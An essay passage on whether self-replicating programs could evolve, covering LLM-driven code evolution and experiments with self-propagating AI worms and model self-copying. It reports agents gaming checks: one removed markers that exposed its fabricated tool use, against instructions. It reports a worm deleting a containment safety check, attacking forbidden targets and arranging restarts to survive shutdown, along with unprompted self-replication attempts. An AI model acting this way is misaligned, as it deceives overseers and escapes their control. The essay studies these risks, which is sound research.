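- In August 2026, Australian police charged two men as alleged "principal participants" in TeamPCP, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* links the group to Mini Shai-Hulud.

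Each time someone compiled the worm's source code, the build process automatically scrambled the text inside the program in a new way, so two builds of identical code looked completely different. Like packing, this changed only the program's appearance, and the variation came from the people who built the worm, not from errors when it copied itself.

### Worms that nobody revised

Some worms keep circulating after people stop working on them. They are the best evidence of what replication achieves by itself, and they mostly stay the same.

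Shai-Hulud is a recent example. In May 2026, attackers used a hijacked account to publish 639 infected versions of packages in an hour. The worm then seemed to have died out, but Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that it reappeared in four packages after 111 days. Its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, was identical to the one from May. Changing a single bit would have changed the hash, so the worm had no copying errors after 111 days.

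It may not have been reproducing all that time. It could have sat unused on somebody's machine, or a person could have uploaded the old file again. If it did go through many generations, the result is what we would expect from near-perfect copying.

The Klez email worm first spread in 2001, and Ul Haq and colleagues studied files collected more than a decade later. Of the 750 Klez files, 585 (78%) were still the same version. The other 165 fell into 63 versions, 47 of which consisted of a single file. Some of these versions could be accidental mutants, but none had become common in the sample. Loring was even more uniform, with 215 of its 216 files belonging to one version.

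These figures count files in a collection, not infected machines, and nobody knows how many times the worms had copied themselves. It's also impossible to tell from the figures whether a version's developers had abandoned it. Still, there is no evidence in them that a worm gradually gains new functions when left alone.

Old worms also seem to survive without needing to change. Security software puts uneven selection pressure on malware, although Iliopoulos and colleagues expected that pressure to be very strong. The copy of Shai-Hulud that reappeared in September got past npm's new malware scanner even though its hash had been public for months. Many machines have no up-to-date protection. A worm can persist on them for years as an exact copy, and a variant that hid better would have little advantage there.

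A lack of variation limits these worms even more. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that each conventional worm exploits a fixed set of weaknesses that its designers chose in advance. As owners fix those weaknesses, the worm has fewer machines to infect. It can only become rarer unless someone revises it or a very unlikely series of accidents helps it.

### What the record can miss

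Analysts can study only the malware that somebody finds, and a variant that evolved to avoid detection would be among the hardest to find. Ul Haq and colleagues chose families with more than 100 files that antivirus products could label with high confidence. A descendant that had changed too much for the products to recognise would have been left out of the sample. The damaged copy of CIH shows that even a small accident can hide a virus from most scanners. The WildList has a similar bias, because it includes only what its contributors noticed and reported.

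This bias probably hides small changes better than large ones. A worm that gained a useful ability and spread widely would cause trouble, and researchers analyze prominent worms in detail, as they did with Shai-Hulud. So the record is fairly good evidence that no major worm has evolved an important new function by accident, but much weaker evidence about variants that appeared on a few machines and died out.

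Analysts also have to infer who made a change. Datadog Security Labs compared the published Shai-Hulud code with 22 techniques that earlier reports had attributed to TeamPCP, and found 19 of them. That is good evidence that the code came from TeamPCP, but it doesn't show who wrote each part. Publishing the code has made attribution harder, because anyone can now use it. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that this may have been one reason for releasing it.

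It is fairly safe to attribute a large change to a programmer, since hundreds of working functions don't appear by accident. Small changes are harder to judge. Spafford attributed even differences of two or three instructions to programmers, and was probably right about most of them. But an analyst who assumes that every change was deliberate will also mistake the occasional mutation for a programmer's work, and there is usually no way to check.

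The biggest limitation of this record is that almost none of these programs had a regular source of random variation. We can therefore learn from it that ordinary malware rarely, if ever, gains functions by accident, but little about what a self-replicator with a steady supply of survivable mutations would do. The corrupted Word viruses were the closest thing to a test of that on ordinary computers, but Iliopoulos and colleagues don't report what became of their descendants.

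## Experiments in which language models supply the variation

Ordinary worms and viruses lack a regular supply of workable changes. A language model, which learns to predict text and code from a huge number of examples, can supply them by taking a working program and writing a changed version that usually still runs. Since 2022, researchers have used such models in place of random mutation, with some impressive results, but people have kept control of most of the other steps.

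### From random edits to informed ones

The approach began with *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which used a small model trained on changes programmers had made to files on GitHub, along with their short messages describing each change. Given a program and a message asking for, say, a small change to one function, the model writes an edit that a programmer might have made.

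In one test, Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after dividing the sum by two. The first four bugs were wrong variable names, and the fifth changed the two to a three. Each method had to fix every bug in a single edit. Random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each added bug, and never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate fell only when the fifth bug, a different kind of mistake, was added.

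This could matter a great deal for evolution. Avida's programs reached their hardest function through more than a hundred separate random mutations, and most intermediate programs had to be good enough to survive. A model that makes several matching changes at once needs fewer intermediates. But the test somewhat favoured the model, because the bugs made ordinary code look odd, and a model trained on ordinary code should be good at restoring it.

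In the main experiment, the programs described two-dimensional walking robots made of weights and springs, and the model had seen no such programs in training. Each run started from one simple hand-written program and tested about a million edits. The system sorted the robots into 1,728 categories by height, width and mass. It kept a new program if its category was empty or if its robot walked farther than the best one so far in that category. This method, called MAP-Elites, keeps mediocre programs that are unlike the others because edits to them might produce better ones. Most of the starting programs produced robots in nearly every category. Training the model further on the edits that had survived made it much better at producing new ones.

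Lehman and colleagues didn't think they had achieved open-ended evolution. They distinguished weak open-endedness, in which discovery eventually levels off, from strong open-endedness, in which it never does, and wrote that no algorithm came close to the strong kind. They suspected that the environment was the obstacle. Human inventions change the world for later inventors. Doors, for example, made keys worth inventing, and keys made lock picks worth inventing. A flat simulated track, however, stays the same no matter how many robots walk along it.

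### What people fix in advance

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applied the same idea on a larger scale, to problems including matrix multiplication, scheduling and chip design. Systems of this kind repeat four steps:

1. **Select a parent.** The system picks from the better programs found so far, following a rule that people wrote.
2. **Propose a change.** A language model writes a new version. People choose the model and write its instructions, but nobody chooses the change.
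3. **Test it.** An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. People normally supply the evaluator.
4. **Keep or discard it.** Programs that score well join the collection of possible parents. People set this rule too.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as one that "mimics natural selection". The resemblance is limited because the programs depend on something else to copy them.

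The preparation can also be substantial. A programmer writes the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator before AlphaEvolve begins, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. They often understood what they wanted only after seeing how the system responded to their first attempt to specify it.

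The method is no longer confined to one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In AlphaEvolve, the program that changes is separate from the system that changes it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this separation by evolving coding agents that could rewrite part of their own code. Each agent consists of a language model and an agent harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Each agent could rewrite its harness, which is normally fixed, but the language model inside stayed the same.

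The experiment began with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent read records of its test results, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The system then tested the resulting agent on programming tasks. It discarded agents that no longer ran or could no longer edit code, and kept all the others, including weak ones.

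The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench tasks, which require changes to existing Python projects. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One agent became able to replace a specific piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

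In one of two control runs, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents never got to improve others, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and progress suffered because one bad change held back everything after it. The ancestors of the agent that scored best on SWE-bench included two that had scored worse than their parents. The changes also helped when the agents ran on a newer language model, with which the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

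These agents come closer to self-replicators than AlphaEvolve's programs do, since each produces a modified version of itself that can do the same. But the system chose which agents produced offspring, largely by test score.

Several successors had appeared by late 2026, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places two of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-agent, in the same line of work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem, which is runtime adaptation unless later copies inherit the new tools.

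Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, compared the leading approaches that November, using 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and added a new system called ELITE:

| Agent | What guides the choice of changes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None made yet | 60.0% |
| ELITE | The model's reading of the code | 85.6% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Each agent's test scores | 86.7% |
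| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Test scores of an agent's descendants | 88.3% |

The gap between the best and worst of the three evolved agents is less than two of the 60 tasks. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 experiment, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 50%.

ELITE is the most surprising of the three because it uses no test scores while it evolves. The model suggests several improvements and adds each to a separate copy of the same parent. It then reads the results and combines the compatible parts into a single descendant. Automatic checks confirm only that the descendant runs properly. Ren and colleagues found that performance collapsed without such checks.

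Some human direction remains without the scores, because the model still has instructions to produce a better coding agent and judges what is better from what it learned in training. Each generation also has only one descendant, so there is no competition. ELITE's process looks more like a language model revising its own work than like natural selection.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents added lasting memory and ways of tracking their own performance. Improvement procedures that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also helped with grading mathematics. The main experiments still fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents. The paper says they "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

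### Gaming the score

This kind of search favours whatever raises the score, which may not be what people wanted. The clearest example is a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes made up an account of using a tool, including test results, instead of using it. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that didn't do this.

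To catch made-up accounts of tool use, the researchers had the agents' code record a special marker each time a tool ran. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating the records, and the agent lost points. After only two changes, one lineage produced an agent with a perfect score. This agent had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker could no longer detect the made-up accounts, which continued. Another agent earned the second-highest score with changes that did reduce the number of made-up accounts.

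The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They found that this sort of gaming happened more often when they left it visible.

Programs can also fit a test too closely without interfering with it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs by four AlphaEvolve-style systems. They rescored a sample of the programming-contest results on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one case, the public score improved while the private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

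A self-replicator's success on an open network would depend only on how many copies it left. Any trick that produced more copies would count as success, rather than as gaming a separate score.

### How varied the proposals are

Most proposals seem to run. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best score during a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. In the typical case, all ten new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically earned about three-quarters of its score. These prompts may be better than average, since each had already led to a success. Even so, the results are far better than those of random changes to redcode, nearly all of which were harmful.

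However, a change can work without being a new idea. The most common kind of edit in the 121 runs adjusted numbers in an existing method. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers automatically, with only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the run's final result. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

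Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to see where the models' edits would lead. They used programs that steered an agent around a grid, written in a small language made for the purpose. A model changed a program 300 times in a row, and the researchers accepted every valid change. In 87% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures, whereas random mutation produced about 143. Some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs.

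The result depended heavily on the instructions and the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" kept one model producing new structures throughout, and a model that reasoned before answering produced as many as 225. Gurkan and colleagues also measured the programs' structure rather than their behaviour, so their measure misses changes that affect only behaviour, such as swapping "left" for "right". Still, a self-replicator that used a model to rewrite itself might keep returning to earlier versions unless something in its surroundings rewarded new ones.

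### Digital Red Queen

Rivals that keep improving are one possible source of that reward. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI tested this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026), using Core War, the programming game whose language had proved brittle under random mutation. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep adapting because their competitors do.

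Core War programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. They can overwrite one another's instructions, and the goal is to be the last one running. In a battle of N warriors over T steps, each step awards N/T points, split equally among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5.

Each run began with one warrior written by a person. In the first round, the system evolved a second warrior to beat it. In every later round, the system evolved a new warrior against earlier champions, which stayed fixed. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the edits. It received a manual for the game and a warrior to improve, but no results from the battles. Within each round, the system used MAP-Elites to preserve warriors that differed in how much memory they covered and how many processes they started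 during a battle. Performance fell when the researchers removed MAP-Elites.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of them on average. After 1,000 edits per opponent, the evolved warriors as a group could beat or tie 96.3%. But each had specialised in its own opponent, and on average could beat or tie 27.9% of the 294.

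Repeated rounds produced more versatile warriors. Across 96 runs, champions from later rounds beat or tied, on average, a larger share of 317 human-written warriors. The search never used those matches to score warriors. One especially strong warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones.

The rounds could have produced cycles, with A losing to B, B to C and C to A. Training against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

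Over successive rounds, champions from separate runs increasingly did well or badly against the same human-written opponents, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to insects and mammals evolving eyes independently. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. The comparison of code relied on a numerical summary of the text, which might not detect that two programs work alike if they look different.

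Kumar and colleagues didn't run their system with random mutation, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the language model. Redcode's brittleness may have mattered less in their system because it stored and copied the winners, whereas the redcode programs that Ofria and colleagues tested had to copy themselves. Other researchers had evolved good warriors by random mutation, though mostly in smaller memories.

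Each champion gives the next one something new to overcome, which resembles one of Soros and Stanley's conditions for open-endedness, but the system falls short in other respects. The scoring rule never changes, and no warrior can exceed 100 instructions. Each new champion also makes up a smaller share of the opposition than the last, so the challenge changes less and less. In later rounds the champions' behaviour changed more slowly, and the runs were drifting towards a single all-purpose way of playing. This looks like Lehman's weak open-endedness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a larger system, with many warriors adapting at the same time, would be closer to nature.

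Some evolved warriors copied themselves during battles, because a warrior with several copies is harder to kill. The copying ended with the battle. The researchers' scoring rule then determined what passed to the next round, so the warriors did not reproduce themselves from one round to the next.

### Whether anyone designed these capabilities

There is a good case that nobody designed the new capabilities in these experiments. No person wrote the strongest Core War warriors or told the coding agents which tools to build, and later versions inherited what worked. The solutions weren't already in the language models either. The model behind Digital Red Queen could hardly play Core War until selection had accumulated its better edits, and the model behind the walking robots had never seen programs for such robots. Human knowledge in the training data helped in both cases, but it doesn't seem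 to explain the results fully.

However, people chose the goal, the evaluator, the budget and the training data. The goal matters most, because an undesigned capability is one that nobody asked for. The researchers asked for stronger warriors and better coding agents, and got them. They didn't ask for lasting memory or a second model to check the first one's work, but these were means to that goal. If every unplanned means counted as an undesigned capability, almost any successful search would produce one. Programmers have also built such features many times, so a model could have learned them from human code.

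The agent that removed the markers is a better candidate. Nobody wanted it to remove them, it had been instructed not to, and any descendants would have inherited the change. But it resembles Tierra's first parasites, which also did well by losing a piece of code under rules that happened to reward the loss.

Random mutations have no purpose, but a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine describes a feature before adding it. A program could therefore gain a capability that was designed without human direction, and on an open network only the lack of human direction would matter. *TerraLingua* (2026) partly removes human direction by giving its language-model agents no preset objective, although people still trained the models.

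Hintze bred self-reproducing language models, a further step away from human control. Each small model wrote out a "genome", a text that was both the program for training its offspring and their training data. The environment ran every genome under the same rules without inspecting it. Lineages improved under selection, but their variation came from mistakes in writing out the genome, not from informed edits. In the first lineage, 17 of 60 offspring differed from their parent, and none of the 17 could reproduce.

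Selection also tends to reduce the rate of such mistakes, since most are harmful. A language model could in principle memorise its genome perfectly, and its lineage would then stop evolving. When Hintze let models copy and mutate their internal parameters instead, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or improved a little and stalled.

None of these experiments combined a capable model's edits with survival that depended only on copying. The experiments with skilful edits relied on people to decide what survived, and the models that had to reproduce by themselves varied mostly by accident.

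## Experiments with self-propagating AI agents

An AI agent that breaks into computers and copies itself comes closer to the missing combination, because it uses a capable model and each copy lasts only if it finds a machine to run on. Researchers worry more generally about "autonomous replication and adaptation", which *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control.

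"Adaptation" in that phrase mostly means runtime adaptation, such as working out how to run a program on an unfamiliar machine. Evolution also depends on whether copies inherit the result, which few of the experiments set out to test.

### Early tests of the separate steps

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the abilities an agent would need to replicate by itself: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) off the machine that holds them, getting the copy running elsewhere, and keeping it running. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the five, Anthropic's Claude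 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

RepliBench scored the steps separately, and completing all of them in a row is harder. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time gets through the whole sequence about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-copying from start to finish. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, an agent using a model with 32 billion weights produced a working copy in 70% of trials. But the agent already had access to the machine it was copying itself to, so it didn't have to break in. Hintze notes that the copies were also exact, so they couldn't evolve.

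Most of these tests measured what an agent could do after someone told it to replicate. It is less clear whether agents would try without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao in which more than half of the models attempted to replicate themselves under operational pressure. They also report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In an Anthropic test in August 2026, agents with conflicting tasks wrote self-replicating code that nobody had asked for. Agents may therefore sometimes create self-replicating code without being asked, but that code would still need heritable variation to evolve.

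### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports the fullest test so far. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a worm driven by a language model and released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, with no human guiding the worm.

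The worm started on one machine and looked for others it could reach. It picked one, examined it, guessed at a possible weakness and wrote an attack. If the attack failed, the worm could revise its plan or try a different idea. If it succeeded, the worm installed a copy of itself, which began looking for its own targets. Conventional worms can't write new attacks in this way.

The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it without going through a company. It was also small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU, the kind of processor most language models need.

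By the end of a run, the worm had copied itself to 20.4 of the 33 machines on average. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies, and the average run reached about five. Most individual attempts failed, however:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far, all runs |
|---|---|
| Chose a machine to attack | 954 |
| Correctly identified its weakness | 785 |
| Took full control of it | 346 |
| Started a working copy there | 306 |

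About a third of attempts therefore produced a copy. When the worm had identified a weakness but couldn't take control, the usual reason was a mistake in the attack code it had written, although the approach was generally sound.

Three of the machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. It could do this because the researchers had given it a searchable collection of published security information, which included attack instructions for two of the machines.

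The worm could thus do something its model had not learned in training, whereas a conventional worm would have needed a new version from its author. But people had found the weaknesses and written the instructions, which the worm looked up and applied. This is runtime adaptation, and it did not require copies to inherit anything, because a copy that met the same weakness elsewhere could look up the instructions again.

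### What the researchers made easy

Every machine on the network had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. Any machine could reach any other, which well-designed networks prevent. The researchers call this concentration of vulnerable machines artificial. They wanted to know whether the worm could work out an attack, and didn't test whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones or survive when defenders responded.

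The worm kept making errors when it tried to install itself with commands it had written, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged its code, installed whatever it needed and started the new copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself in 88% of the cases where it had taken control of a machine. At this stage, the model mainly dealt with problems that arose when a tool failed on an unusual machine.

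People wrote the Toronto worm's copying routine, and the model normally only used it. In Tierra, the copying routine was part of the code that mutated, and both the parasites and the hyper-parasites exploited how it worked.

The main runs also left out the hardest part of the copying, which is setting up a language model on the new machine. Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have GPUs, and the researchers didn't have enough GPUs to equip those five in every run. Instead, all the copies sent their questions to a shared pool of 30 GPUs that the researchers ran. In a separate test, the agent began with full access to a machine with a GPU and had to set up both a language model and a copy of itself there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

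The researchers also made the worm weaker than it could have been by giving it no means of hiding and using a model well behind the best available. The experiment is good evidence that an AI agent can spread through a poorly protected network by itself, but much weaker evidence of how far one would get on the internet.

### What the copies inherited

Every copy began with essentially the same code and used the same model, which the researchers never retrained. Each new copy also received some information from its parent, including which machines remained to attack. The copies shared any passwords they found, so one copy could log in to a machine with a password that another had just discovered elsewhere.

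In one run, the researchers mistakenly included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the passwords and shared them among its copies, which helped it spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to shut down every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave. The researchers left this run out of their main results.

The later copies benefited from the passwords an earlier one had found, but those passwords would usually be worthless on another network. Inheriting a password gives a copy access to a system without making it any better at breaking into others.

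Much of the worm's success against the harder machines came from repeated attempts. When one copy failed, others tried the same target, and each attempt could go differently because a language model's answers vary by chance. The worm compromised one machine only once in 54 attempts across all the runs.

If each attempt on a machine has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89), even if no copy learns anything from the others. Someone who saw the worm fail nine times and then succeed might conclude that it had improved, even though its chance of success was 20% each time.

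If the worm had been accumulating improvements, later generations should have succeeded more often per attempt than earlier ones against equally difficult machines. The published results don't include that comparison, but they show no obvious sign of improvement, since the worm spread at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed as the easier machines ran out.

Some copies of the worm edited their own code, though the researchers hadn't planned this or told the worm to improve its code.

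In one kind of incident, the agent found a list of machines that its code forbade it to attack and removed its target from the list. In another, the agent deleted a safety check meant to stop the worm from running outside the laboratory. In early experiments, this check also mistakenly stopped copies from starting on two operating systems used inside the laboratory. Several times, the parent read the error message from its failed copy, found the check in the copy's code, deleted it and got the copy running. The researchers had also built barriers outside the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't edit them, and the worm did not get past these.

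Deleting the check comes close to heritable change without human direction. The parent altered its offspring's code, and the offspring ran with the change, which let the worm reproduce where it otherwise couldn't. If that offspring then copied its own code to another machine, the change would presumably have been copied too, although the researchers don't report tracking it further.

However, the change removed an obstacle without giving the worm a new function, much as the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment removed the markers that exposed its fabrications. The researchers had also intended the worm to run on those machines, so the edit repaired a fault in their design.

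In two runs, the agent arranged, without being asked, for a new copy to restart automatically if someone shut it down. This added a function, but the agent made the change on the machine it had taken over rather than in the worm's own code, so later copies would not have inherited it.

Inheritance matters less to this worm than to an organism, because every copy has a model that can solve such problems afresh. A copy that meets the same obstacle as its parent can work out the same edit again, whereas a bird can't work out how to grow a wing and has to inherit it. The model makes the worm more flexible than ordinary malware, but the worm's abilities could stay limited to what that fixed model can work out, however long it spreads. To go further, copies would have to build on one another's changes, and the researchers report no case of that.

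The runs were also too short to rule it out. They reached at most seven generations, with a few dozen copies at a time, whereas the Avida runs that produced EQU lasted about 16,000 generations.

### Copying the model itself

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested what the main Toronto runs had left out. Their agent had to break into a server and install everything it needed to run there, including the model's weights, the agent harness and the prompt with its instructions.

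An open-weight model with 27 billion weights succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, not counting 11 in which it refused. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead of copying themselves.

A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave the 27-billion-weight model a single prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to the United States, the copy there copied itself to Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

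The targets were easy to attack in this experiment too. Each had one simple weakness, no defences and a suitable GPU, and stored login details where real servers rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. They think finding vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs is probably the main obstacle to this kind of replication on the internet.

In the chain from Canada to India, each copy received the same weights and the same prompt. Copies in the wider set of experiments differed in where they kept their files and how they started up, but this variation didn't give them different abilities.

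In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending its own. This worked just as well for replication, but the copy would not inherit any changes to the parent's weights.

Identical weights also prevented selection from acting on the model's tendency to refuse the task. In one set of trials at the third machine in a chain, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. A copy that refuses leaves no descendants, so selection would favour lineages that refused less often if this tendency varied between lineages and was inherited. But all the copies had the same weights, so whether one refused depended on chance and on the instructions the researchers had chosen.

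Hintze tried a form of reproduction that changes the model. A small parent model with 0.6 billion weights generated a large amount of text, and a new model, starting from random weights, learned from it. Hintze also trained the parent to write the program that ran this process, so that the child could learn to write it too.

The child copied the program almost perfectly. But after two or three days on a single GPU, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. Teaching therefore produces differences between parent and child, but so far they are mostly losses.

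It also works only for models too weak to start the process. The smallest model that could write a self-replicating program in Hintze's tests had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model that was practical to teach. A third possibility is for a model to copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further, but Hintze didn't test this.

Exact copying avoids the losses, and selection may favour it. In Hintze's experiments with models that mutated their own weights, lineages in 12 populations independently disabled the instruction that caused the mutations. These lineages took over because none of their offspring were defective.

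### Small models on cheap devices

A self-replicator that needs a data-centre GPU can run on relatively few machines. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, asked whether one could run on cheap household electronics. They estimated that small models "may be months away" from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes.

They based this on three main tests, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises:

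- A model with 9 billion weights had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types.
- The researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes. It ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a paragraph of 300 tokens would take about 13 minutes.
- An agent had to copy itself across 8 simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, reached all 8 in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the full cycle.

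Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a population that takes days to double. They also think defenders would struggle to get rid of it, since disabling any one device would leave the others running.

That slowness would also limit evolution. At three days per generation, the 31,500 generations that *E. coli* needed to gain the ability to feed on citrate would take about 260 years. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model could make bigger changes in each generation than a bacterium does. Zhou and Freeman tested only whether a model could be copied, so their results provide no evidence about whether copies would change.

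Copying was also much easier in the test than it would be on real devices. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, which is why Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that Zhou and Freeman removed some security steps. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, the model that directed the copying, so it stayed on a separate server. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

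Critics thought the warning went well beyond the evidence. According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued on X that the models had not replicated themselves, hacked anything or shown any agency, and that the researchers had designed the tests to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and saw the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat "less novel than it seems".

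Kurtzer's first two points about the copying test seem right. The agent didn't need to break in, and the model controlling it never moved onto the devices. Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged both limits, and the objections don't apply to the earlier experiments by Palisade and the Toronto team, whose agents did have to break in. In Palisade's chain, the copied model then directed the next attack. Nobody has shown a model doing all of this from a cheap device.

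Small models also make a lot of mistakes. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Saxton ran a far smaller model, with 1 billion weights, on a home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

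Zhou and Freeman also predicted that a small model would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their historical rate, though they called this a rough estimate. As of the start of December, no published test appeared to show a small model reaching that level.

The 27-billion-weight model in Palisade's experiment had already completed a full cycle in May, but on a data-centre GPU and against different targets, so that result doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. Even if the prediction comes true, it will show only that a small model can pass a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman suggest that small replicators carrying their own weights could follow soon afterwards, but passing the test wouldn't demonstrate that.

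### Outside the laboratory

Attackers have started using language models too, though in simpler ways. In November 2025, Google reported on malware that queries a language model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't detect it. Google considered the malware experimental.

Unlike ordinary worms, a program like this could pass changes on to its later copies if it replaces its old code with the rewritten version. These changes are cosmetic if the program still does the same things as before, but a language model can also change what a program does, by mistake or because it was instructed to. So far this is only a possibility, since Google's report did not describe a lineage that gained new functions in this way. Malware that relies on a company's model stops changing if the company cuts off its access, which is one reason the Toronto team used a model that anyone can run.

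Other attackers have used AI agents that did not replicate themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which an agent did 80% to 90% of the work. People still had to step in at four to six critical points in each campaign.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about attacks more generally. It found that AI had made them faster and cheaper, but that the attacks were not novel.

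## Arguments and forecasts about the open internet

No researcher has released a self-replicator onto the open internet to see whether it would evolve, so predictions rest on theory, experiments in small sealed networks, and analogies with bacteria, pests and farm animals. Soros and Stanley's four conditions for open-ended evolution are a reasonable place to start, although the two wrote them for simulated worlds.

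### The internet and the conditions for open-endedness

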